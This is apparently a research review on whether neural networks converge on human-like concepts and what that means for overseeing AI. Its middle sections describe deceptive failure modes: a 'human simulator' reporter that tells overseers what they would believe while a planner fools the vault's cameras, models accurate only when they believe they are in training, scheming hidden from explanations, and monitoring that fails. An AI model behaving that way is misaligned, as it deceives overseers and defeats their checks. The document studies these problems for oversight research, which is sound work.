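Existing networks have more in common than their different inputs suggest, because people produced or selected nearly all of their training data. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. People also decide what to photograph, write about and keep. For example, a vision model and a language model both learn about cars from data made by people, who build cars, photograph them and discuss them.

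This affects the idealised argument of Huh and colleagues, in which a camera and a writer report the same sequence of events. In practice, people choose what to photograph and write about. If they mostly choose pets, dogs will appear alongside leashes more often in both datasets than they do in the world. Networks trained on the two datasets could then learn the same exaggerated association and agree closely with each other.

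Those who expect convergence reply that broader data would remove such quirks. A network trained only on holiday photographs may learn odd things about dogs, but one that also learned from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would have fewer oddities. This is a good reply to the charge that current datasets are narrow, but critics answer that people designed the satellites, chose the diagnostic categories and developed the methods for measuring proteins. A broader collection would therefore cover more of the world as people measure it, without being a neutral sample.

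Philosophers of science have long had a version of this dispute about convergent realism, the view to which Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis. Landau and Keren point out that the hypothesis can also be read more modestly, to mean that networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, which leaves open what that reality is like. Measured similarity between networks is compatible with this modest reading, and Landau and Keren argue that it does not justify the realist one.

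Critics of realism often point to concepts that changed when one theory replaced another. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, the rest mass of a system generally isn't the sum of the rest masses of its parts. Yet the two theories make nearly the same predictions at everyday speeds. Similarly, two networks might make nearly identical predictions about ordinary objects while using different physical concepts. A realist can answer that relativity explains why Newton's concept works at low speeds, so the old concept approximated something real.

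The argument from filtering is strongest against the claim that networks have found the one true description of reality. It doesn't show that their concepts are false, because a camera that records only visible light still records real edges. Filtering may even help oversight, since training on human data makes networks more likely to learn human concepts. But the agreement would then depend on how developers currently train models, and it could weaken if they trained them differently.

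### The Umwelt

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. In his account, a tick waiting for a mammal responds to the smell of butyric acid, then to warmth, then to the feel of bare skin, and to almost nothing else. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of bees, which cannot see red but can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us.

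On this view, a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which depends on its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and energy supply. For a neural network, the corresponding constraints are its architecture, data and training objective. Systems with overlapping constraints should share some representations and differ in others.

If there is one best representation, differences between two systems suggest error or incomplete learning, but Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are useful adaptations. Human vision, for example, is sharp only near the centre of the gaze, and seeing everything that sharply would require a brain about ten times as large. People's representations also vary with experience. Learning to read produces a specialised region of the visual system, and spending a childhood playing Pokémon appears to do the same.

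The hypothesis allows for universal concepts. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle, so perhaps every animal that moves around represents obstacles. Bosch and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon and explain them by overlapping constraints.

Animals are not a decisive counterexample to convergence, because Huh and colleagues predict agreement only as far as two systems receive the same information and have the capacity to use it. A bee differs from us in both respects. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations, because its other constraints would remain. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. Bosch and colleagues' own hypothesis can also explain any result unless researchers specify the relevant constraints in advance, since they can always find an overlap to explain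 agreement or a difference to explain disagreement. For example, light-sensitive cells evolved several times, which Bosch and colleagues attribute to constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level".

The argument about sampling is more convincing. Most comparisons use convolutional networks or transformers, which share strong built-in assumptions. The vision models usually learn from photographs of human surroundings, often with categories that people named. Researchers may therefore have mistaken similarities within one cluster of systems, which includes humans, for a universal pattern.

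### One skull, two networks

All these arguments concern learners whose data or circumstances differ. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with the same architecture and outputs.

Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image and covers every input on the grid. Researchers can display each neuron's activity as an image in the same way, so they can see everything the network does inside.

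One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the software mutated the networks that generated those images, gradually adding neurons and connections. The process had no fixed target, and one line of descent eventually produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it with stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

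The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but they represent them differently inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the internal patterns are irregular, and the two halves of the skull become symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or close one eye, but the result still looks like a skull. Similar changes in the trained network distort the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning.

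Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do work that one could do, such as drawing each side of a symmetrical face, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The team checked whether the choice of axes was hiding a tidy structure, but other axes and changes in random directions gave the same impression. The pattern also held for two other pictures and for networks with a more conventional type of neuron.

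So identical outputs can come from different representations even when the comparison covers every input. Training history seems to explain the difference. Picbreeder users came across symmetry early and built later pictures on it. In an older experiment, an evolutionary algorithm given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target to reproduce produced networks more bloated than the originals, so gradient descent is probably not the only cause.

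The result may not apply directly to large models. A network that draws one skull doesn't face the pressure from many tasks that Huh and colleagues rely on, and nothing in its data rewards learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. The comparison was also between an evolved network and a trained one, whereas most claims about convergence concern networks trained by similar methods, and two such networks might be fractured in the same way. Finally, people selected the evolved network's ancestors, probably favouring regular shapes because they found them attractive. Human taste may therefore partly explain why its structure is legible to humans, which fits Kulveit's hypothesis rather well.

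For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong each time when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answered correctly. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or enough separate ones to cover the common cases, and its answers alone cannot show which. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fracture persists where data are scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge.

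Ordinary training can also produce well-separated representations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each combination of the five outputs became a single symbol, so nothing in the data showed that there were five parts. Each process had a three-dimensional state, so tracking the joint state of all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The activations of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, came to occupy about 10 dimensions. Larger transformers with room for the full joint state gave similar results. Even when the processes depended on one another, so that separating them made predictions worse, the networks separated them first and added dimensions later.

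This suggests that transformers tend to divide the world into parts. But Shai and colleagues built the parts into their data, so the result cannot show whether a network trained on real data would find the parts people recognise.

Changing how a network is trained can also reduce the fracture. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalised the first when its activations were hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly developed patterns that better followed the butterfly's symmetry. Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The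 fastest version reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as the standard method. So gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracture, but a network's internal organisation does depend on pressures that the task does not specify.

### What would separate the two views

Researchers can test the reply that broader data remove quirks, but they would have to broaden each network's dataset while keeping the sources separate, for instance by training one network on echolocation and another on photographs of different places. Otherwise, the networks might become more similar simply because their datasets overlap more. If the world determines the concepts, the networks should grow more alike as they improve, at least about things both can detect. If shared conditions matter more, the networks should at some point stop growing more alike and remain in separate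 clusters.

Comparisons with other animals would also help test this view. Bosch and colleagues ask which networks resemble humans, which resemble mice, and how much the two groups overlap. If networks trained on human photographs match human brains but not those of other species, their agreement with us is probably not universal.

Researchers could also train several copies of a network under each set of conditions and study how their representations differ between conditions. Random errors should vary from copy to copy and shrink as the networks improve, while adaptations to particular conditions should appear in every copy trained under those conditions and persist in the best ones.

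Kumar and colleagues suggest a smaller experiment: train one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and so on. At some point the network might begin to represent symmetry once and reuse it, as one would expect if the convergence view is right. Or it might draw every skull correctly while its representations remain just as fractured.

The most relevant test for overseers may be to change the pressures on a single model. Kulveit worries that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can optimise strongly against whatever concept defines the reward. Developers already use this training, and comparing a model's concepts before and after it, especially on unusual cases, would show whether the concepts persist.

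## Three views of what oversight needs from a model's concepts

Some plans for overseeing a model depend more than others on the model keeping human concepts. Some researchers hope to find familiar concepts inside advanced systems and use them to check or change what a system is doing. Others want methods that would work even under an *ontology mismatch*, in which a model's concepts do not map neatly onto those of its overseers. Still others think people could learn the model's concepts, or oversee it using only a few human ones.

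### Finding our concepts inside the machine

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that if superintelligent systems reliably use roughly our concepts, there is "no fundamental barrier" to studying their internals, and people might even be able to edit their goals. An overseer could then look for problems without waiting for bad behaviour. For example, if a model had our concept of deceiving someone, the overseer could check whether that concept was active while the model wrote an ordinary-looking report.

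John Wentworth goes further in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that natural abstractions exist and that a capable system contains a general search process, a part that takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. People would find this process and the system's internal concept of something they want, such as carrying out the user's intention, then rewire the process to pursue that concept. Training can leave a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. This plan would remove that problem because people would set the goal directly, though they would still have to choose a good one.

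According to *Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, specifying the plan's target takes less effort the closer a system's representations are to human abstractions. Wentworth expects that people would usually have to write the target in the system's internal vocabulary instead of finding it ready-made, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier to write than "human values". He doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

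Commenters on Wentworth's post doubted the search process more than the concepts. The chess program Stockfish combines a search with shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If someone changed its goal to collecting as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the shortcuts and the table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the exit is. But if large models are more like Stockfish than a maze solver, giving one a new goal would not make it competent at pursuing it.

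This objection doesn't apply to inspection, which doesn't depend on a search process. Inspection's weakest step is inferring from "the model has this concept" that "an overseer can rely on it". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that concepts corresponding to what we care about may exist but be "very fuzzy". A model might clearly separate lies from honest statements but have no definite classification for an accurate but misleading report, which may be the case the overseer most needs to catch. Even a sharp concept can be hard to extract, because the theorem about natural latents guarantees only that the information is present. A model could also plan something harmful using other features while its concept of deception stayed inactive.

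One commenter therefore preferred methods that can use partial evidence. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and one could point out that its opponent's neurons for making pathogens are active. That would be useful even if nobody understood the rest of the network, whereas rewiring a goal requires understanding much of it. AISafety.info also concedes that there are no data on generally superhuman systems, the systems the argument is about.

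### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from the possibility that AI systems will not think as we do. Its goal is a training method that would make a model report what it knows, however training has shaped its internals.

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a planner searches for actions that lead to such videos. The actions are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that stops a thief could lead to a video that looks the same as one from a plan that lets the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

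If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere. This is the "latent knowledge" in the title. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but one sign they look for is a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves the predictions by doing so.

The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Nobody can label the hard cases correctly, so the developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people can readily spot any tampering, and hope that it also answers honestly on hard ones.

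To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person each use a network of linked variables to work out what is happening. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The person has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". At least two reporters are then possible:

- The *direct translator* checks the predictor's variables for every point, finds the diamond, and gives its location in the person's terms.
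- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, which includes the predicted video and actions v. For a question q, let T(z, q) be the translator's answer and h(v, q) the answer a person would give. The labels come from people, so training chooses a reporter R with a low value of

$$L(R)=\sum_i \ell\big(R(z_i,q_i),\,h(v_i,q_i)\big)$$

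where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The human simulator outputs h(v, q), so it matches every label by construction. In the easy cases people are right, so T(z, q) equals h(v, q) and the translator matches every label too. Training therefore gives both reporters the same score. They come apart only when a plan fools people, and then the translator answers "no" while the simulator answers "yes".

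Labelling mistakes make training favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 examples, the simulator would reproduce all 1,000 labels, including the mistakes, and the translator only 990.

### Why better labels and more cameras may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues favour using more sensors, which would make tampering harder. But a sufficiently capable planner might fool every sensor, and the researchers would rather not depend on an arms race between the people adding sensors and the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

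Better labels might help more. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that observers would miss, and then label the results truthfully. An ordinary human simulator would get those examples wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an unusually careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would label those examples correctly and still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

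AI assistants could help people understand and label harder cases, but Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs. A network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone had the resources to train another system that explains why they fold that way. People could also try to adopt the best predictive model themselves, but if it had no variable for a diamond, they might predict the video perfectly and still not know how to label the diamond's location.

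The familiar example of such a mismatch is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and a machine that represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch that deep is unlikely in physics. A machine might also predict how a society behaves from large-scale patterns that don't involve what individuals believe or want. The researchers worry most about messy mismatches, in which some of a model's computation doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an abstraction.

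### What convergence would change

The two reporters do differ in complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret a scene, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary entry for each concept. Suppose developers add a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, and let C_T and C_H be the complexities of the translator and the simulator. If mistaken labels cost the translator an extra loss e, training prefers it only when

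$$e+\lambda C_T<\lambda C_H$$

Convergence makes C_T smaller. If the predictor already has a variable close to "where the diamond is", the dictionary entry is short. If it represents the room through a vast number of interacting fields, the entry may be very long. C_H is the same in both cases because it depends only on how people think. So if capable systems keep our concepts, honest reporters should be easier to find.

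That still doesn't guarantee an honest reporter. The labels may contain too many mistakes, or the predictor may be so large that even a shared concept is complicated to read out. Convergence could also make the simulator simpler. A model that learned from human writing has to predict what people will say, so it probably represents what a person would believe as well as what is true. Reading out the belief could then be as simple as reading out the truth, and the complexity penalty would no longer separate the simulator from the honest reporter.

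Developers could also try to select for a translator by favouring reporters that answer early. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft happens, while a simulator seems to have to wait for the finished video. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet worked out whether the theft happens. A bad reporter that bases its answer on what people will believe could then answer before a translator.

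After the 2021 work, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* considers pairs of worlds with identical camera footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ between the two. It is hard to reward sensitivity to the theft in particular, because a reporter could also change its answer in response to an irrelevant difference.

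All these failures are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method breaks, which is sensible when the method has to work on systems nobody has built. But this approach gives little evidence about how often real training would produce a human simulator. They report that some optimists expect training on easy questions to work even for very intelligent systems, and they were unsure whether the mismatch of concepts made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. The case for working on the mismatch anyway is that the optimists may be wrong, and a solution to the worst case would work whether or not concepts converge. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a solution exists, which Christiano gave about a 50% chance in 2021.

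### Two recent attempts

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, used the two reporters to motivate a small experiment. They trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each prompt described an evaluator. When the user was wrong, rejecting the answer earned 1 point and agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, they tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a description that had not appeared in training.

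The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit. Only six of nine training runs worked well, and the other three left the model about as agreeable as before.

This is a modest sign that developers can steer a model away from telling evaluators what they want to hear. But whenever agreement earned less than 1 point, the training rewarded honesty, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. The experiment tests how a model extends imperfect feedback. It doesn't involve a mismatch between human and model concepts, since people can also do one-digit addition.

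ARC now hopes to avoid translating concepts one by one. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of why a network does well in training, then use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere. An explanation might show, for example, that a model is accurate only when it believes it is in training. Software would have to find these explanations for networks with trillions of parameters, and people might not need to understand them.

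The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further problem that an explanation limited in size may leave out a tendency to scheme if that tendency doesn't affect performance in training. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation now has much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions, though those answers might not be more comforting.

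### Coining new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people learn macha machine's concepts as they often learn other unfamiliar ones, by inventing a word for each concept that has no human equivalent. They argue that larger models won't automatically close the gap between human and machine concepts. Systems may seem to become more like us as they approach human ability, but those that surpass us will do things we don't yet know how to think about.

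A new word also guards against assuming that a model's concept matches ours. Calling a neuron that responds to positive reviews a "sentiment neuron" suggests that it represents sentiment as we understand it. A made-up name reminds readers that someone still has to check whether it does.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a word to a language model by giving the word a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. They train only those numbers, using prompts that contain the word, along with pairs of better and worse responses. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

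Their first new words were meant to convey human concepts to the model. In their test, an open model called Gemma never met the requested length when asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. It did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7, and after 100 guesses its expected chance of having hit a randomly chosen target was about 20%. Uniform guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Another new word, which stood for variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

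They also tried conveying a concept from the machine to people, which matters more for oversight than the reverse. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them. The researchers then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so that it stood for whatever Gemma treated as "good". Asking for an "extremely good" response in this sense produced effusive writing, with an average score of 3.8 out of 5. Asking for "extremely not good" produced refusals and other responses averaging 3.2. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but the difference in scores is small and the concept is not very different from a human one.

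In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a newer Gemma model to explain words it had learned in this way. They trained one word for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. To test an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards the training examples.

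| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description based on the model's answers to a questionnaire | 83% |
| The first synonym the model gave | 25% |

A long description can change behaviour without capturing the concept. For the word trained on wrong answers, the description contained instructions to use random words, broken sentences and misspellings. It closed 127% of the gap because nonsense scores as even more wrong than the training examples. Someone who read it would learn that the word makes answers bad, but might expect gibberish instead of a plausible mistake.

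Some explanations worked on models but made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different Google model, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4, so both models responded to a meaning of "lack" that people don't share. The weak point of the whole approach is that people can use a word successfully without understanding it.

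### Letting the machine teach

Conversation with a model might give people the understanding they lack. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should keep track of what a person knows, notice misunderstandings, and choose explanations slightly beyond what the person already grasps. In its hypothetical example, a chess system introduces a new strategic idea through a series of puzzles while the player asks questions. An earlier study, in which grandmasters learned from a chess program's choices, makes this more plausible.

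Most of their examples are hypothetical, and the method would be hard to evaluate because the learner's responses are part of it. Two people could have very different conversations about the same concept and come away with different ideas of it.

The larger difficulty is trusting the model. Kim and colleagues accept that a method that relies on a cooperative model is less suited to high-stakes safety work, and that direct inspection may be better for detecting deception. As in the guarded diamond example, if developers reward a teacher for explanations that people find convincing, the teacher may become a human simulator. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, so that a false story would have to stay consistent with what each alteration revealed. That would make lying harder, but the researchers would still need some independent understanding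 of the parts they altered.

### Needing only a few concepts

Overseers may not need to learn most of a machine's concepts. People judge medicines, bridges and electricians largely by results, and they could judge an AI system the same way if they could tell whether the results were good. The best-developed version of this argument is in an appendix by Christiano and colleagues, who use it partly to narrow the problem they are trying to solve.

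On this view, oversight needs a model to answer only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether a person is alive or whether someone has tampered with the camera. A good future shouldn't contain many borderline cases, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The system can leave harder questions, such as what an ideal society would look like, to people who have had more time to think.

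Suppose a machine describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one that was there a minute ago. The machine only has to distinguish whether everything still looks normal because the chair was left alone or because somebody secretly replaced it with a copy. It doesn't have to explain fields or settle the philosophy of identity.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how such answers could guide long-term decisions. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, perhaps one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and picks the one they would trust with the next choice. That version does the same for the following day, and so on. No version has to judge the distant future, but later ones may have learned enough to do so. The scheme assumes that a system can keep people safe fairly easily while it pursues complicated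 plans, and that it has time to wait for their decisions.

Slow manipulation is a serious problem for this view. If tiny machines in someone's brain made them say "7" when asked for a random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an adequate report, because the person has no more detailed idea of how they normally pick a number. But many such small influences could change what a person wants without making any single report clearly false. The chain of trust would then depend on people whose judgement these influences had altered.

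Needing fewer concepts does not remove the need to translate them either. "Is the diamond in the room?" is a single, familiar question, yet the two reporters get the same score on it. Judging results without asking any questions is weaker still, because overseers see only what their instruments record. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that even optimists about monitoring usually expect it to fail once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. A short list of concepts does make the task more manageable, since researchers could check a dozen translations carefully instead of thousands superficially.

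### What each view predicts

The views differ on what overseers will find as systems improve. In the table, "true" means capable systems converge on concepts that include ours, and "partial" means they share our everyday concepts but depart from our concepts in areas where the systems surpass us.

| Approach | If convergence is true | If it is partial | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find shared concepts inside the model | Inspection keeps working on stronger systems, and editing goals may become possible | Inspection works on familiar subjects, but finding nothing suspicious elsewhere means little | Inspection finds less and less that people recognise |
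| Elicit knowledge despite a mismatch | Honest reporters are easier to find, but training can still produce human simulators | Reporters do well on easy questions and may fail without warning on hard ones | Ordinary training tends to favour human simulators, so overseers need a new method |
| Learn the model's concepts | People need few new words and learn them quickly | People can learn some new concepts with good examples and teaching | New words may control a model without anyone understanding them |
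| Rely on a few familiar concepts | Overseers can find and check the concepts they need | The approach works if concepts such as "alive" and "tampered with" are among the shared ones | Even a short list requires difficult translation, and judging by results fails when a system can fool the sensors |

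## Do vision and language models come to measure similarity alike?

If capable networks converge on one model of reality, a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should represent the same things as similar. Huh and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024, and several groups have since repeated the experiment with other measures and larger collections of pictures. They all find some agreement between vision and language models, but they disagree about how detailed it is and whether it keeps growing as models improve.

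### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN, with *k* = 10) is the share of the ten neighbouring pictures whose captions are among the ten neighbouring captions, averaged over all the pictures. Nobody knew in advance which layers should match, so the researchers compared every vision layer with every language layer and kept the highest score.

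The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Those that predicted web text better overlapped more with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP, a vision model whose training included captions, had a higher overlap than models trained on pictures alone, but its overlap dropped after further training on classifying pictures. Language models closer to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

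The highest overlap was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level, but even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and full overlap is noise or a real difference.

Short captions probably explain some of the mismatch between the models, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. In a second dataset with long descriptions, the researchers had a language model summarise each description at several lengths, and the overlap increased with caption length.

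A score such as 0.16 depends on the collection of pictures as well as on the two models being compared. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the activations of four vision models into a common space and measured how far apart the models placed each of the same 1,024 pictures. On the pictures that the vision models agreed about, their match with language models was up to twice as high as on a random selection. Removing the quarter of pictures with the most disagreement raised the match for every pair of models. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet worked out what the pictures that the vision models agree about have in common.

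### Why bigger models score higher by chance

Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them. Gröger and colleagues showed that extra width and extra layers can each raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common.

Width matters most for measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in one model with all those in the other. Take two unrelated layers, each with *d* neurons of equal variance, and *n* items. CKA divides the squared entries of X_cᵀY_c by a term that measures each layer's similarity to itself. Each entry of X_cᵀY_c is a sum of *n* products of unrelated numbers. Its average is zero, but its average square is about *n*, and there are *d*² entries, so the numerator is about *nd*². In the denominator, each layer's own matrix X_cᵀX_c has *d* diagonal entries of about *n* and roughly *d*² other entries whose squares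 average about *n*. The chance level is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}_0\approx\frac{n\,d^2}{n^2d+n\,d^2}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

When *d* is much smaller than *n*, this is close to *d*/*n*. With 1,024 items, two unrelated layers would score about 0.16 if each had 192 neurons, and about 0.89 if each had 8,192. In a space with many more dimensions than items, random points are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two tables of their similarities look alike. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the chance level is lower than these figures, but it still rises with width.

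The chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on width. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's *k* neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its *k* neighbours in the other. The two sets therefore share k²/(n − 1) neighbours on average, and dividing by *k* gives the chance level, k/(n − 1).

Depth affects both measures, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Let M be the number of pairs they search. If the chance scores have mean μ and fall off at least as fast as a bell curve with spread σ, the probability that the highest score exceeds μ by *t* satisfies

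$$P\big(\max s-\mu\ge t\big)\le M\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The right-hand side drops below one only when *t* exceeds σ√(2 ln M), so the expected maximum can grow in proportion to σ√(ln M). This threshold is about 3.4σ for 288 pairs of layers and 4.0σ for 3,200 pairs. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which slows the growth. When Gröger and colleagues ran simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA score still rose steadily as they increased each network's depth from 2 to 128 layers.

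### What survives null calibration

Null calibration corrects for both effects. The researcher shuffles the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. The shuffle must be the same in every layer. After a few hundred shuffles, the researcher takes a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed, and rescales the real score *s*:

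$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything below the threshold scores 0. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large pair scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14. The large pair's raw score was higher only because its chance level was higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the original 1,024 items, using all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For mKNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the apparent global convergence was largely due to width and depth, but a correlation of 0.45 means that some of the trend remains.

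They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby items, and found no agreement after calibration. The models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far away those neighbours were. Similarly, larger video models shared more neighbours with better language models, but calibrated CKA showed no trend.

The group therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same distance between every pair of inputs would also have the same neighbours for every input.

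### Fifteen million pictures

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that two models can therefore agree simply because the collection contains no closer match. If it contains only two cars, both models will probably make them nearest neighbours. Among thousands of cars, a vision model may place a photograph closest to one taken from the same angle, while a language model may place its caption closest to one that describes a car of the same make.

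They kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, first a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from LAION, a dataset gathered from the web. For DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA model, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. Chance overlap is tiny in so large a collection, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues argue that this doesn't establish convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

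Comparing models of the same kind tests whether the overlap fell because matching neighbours is harder in any large collection. As the collection grew to a million, the overlap between models of the same kind fell by half at most, while the overlap between vision and language fell about fiftyfold. Two OpenLLaMA models continued to agree on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, and two DINOv2 models between 35% and 45% of the time. The overlap between vision and language still fell with new layers chosen for each collection, with other models, and with descriptions of about 500 words in place of the captions.

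When the number of neighbours instead grew with the collection, staying at 1% of it (10,000 neighbours among a million items), the overlap was stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The same objection applies to the Aristotelian hypothesis, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. On their account, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was coarse too.

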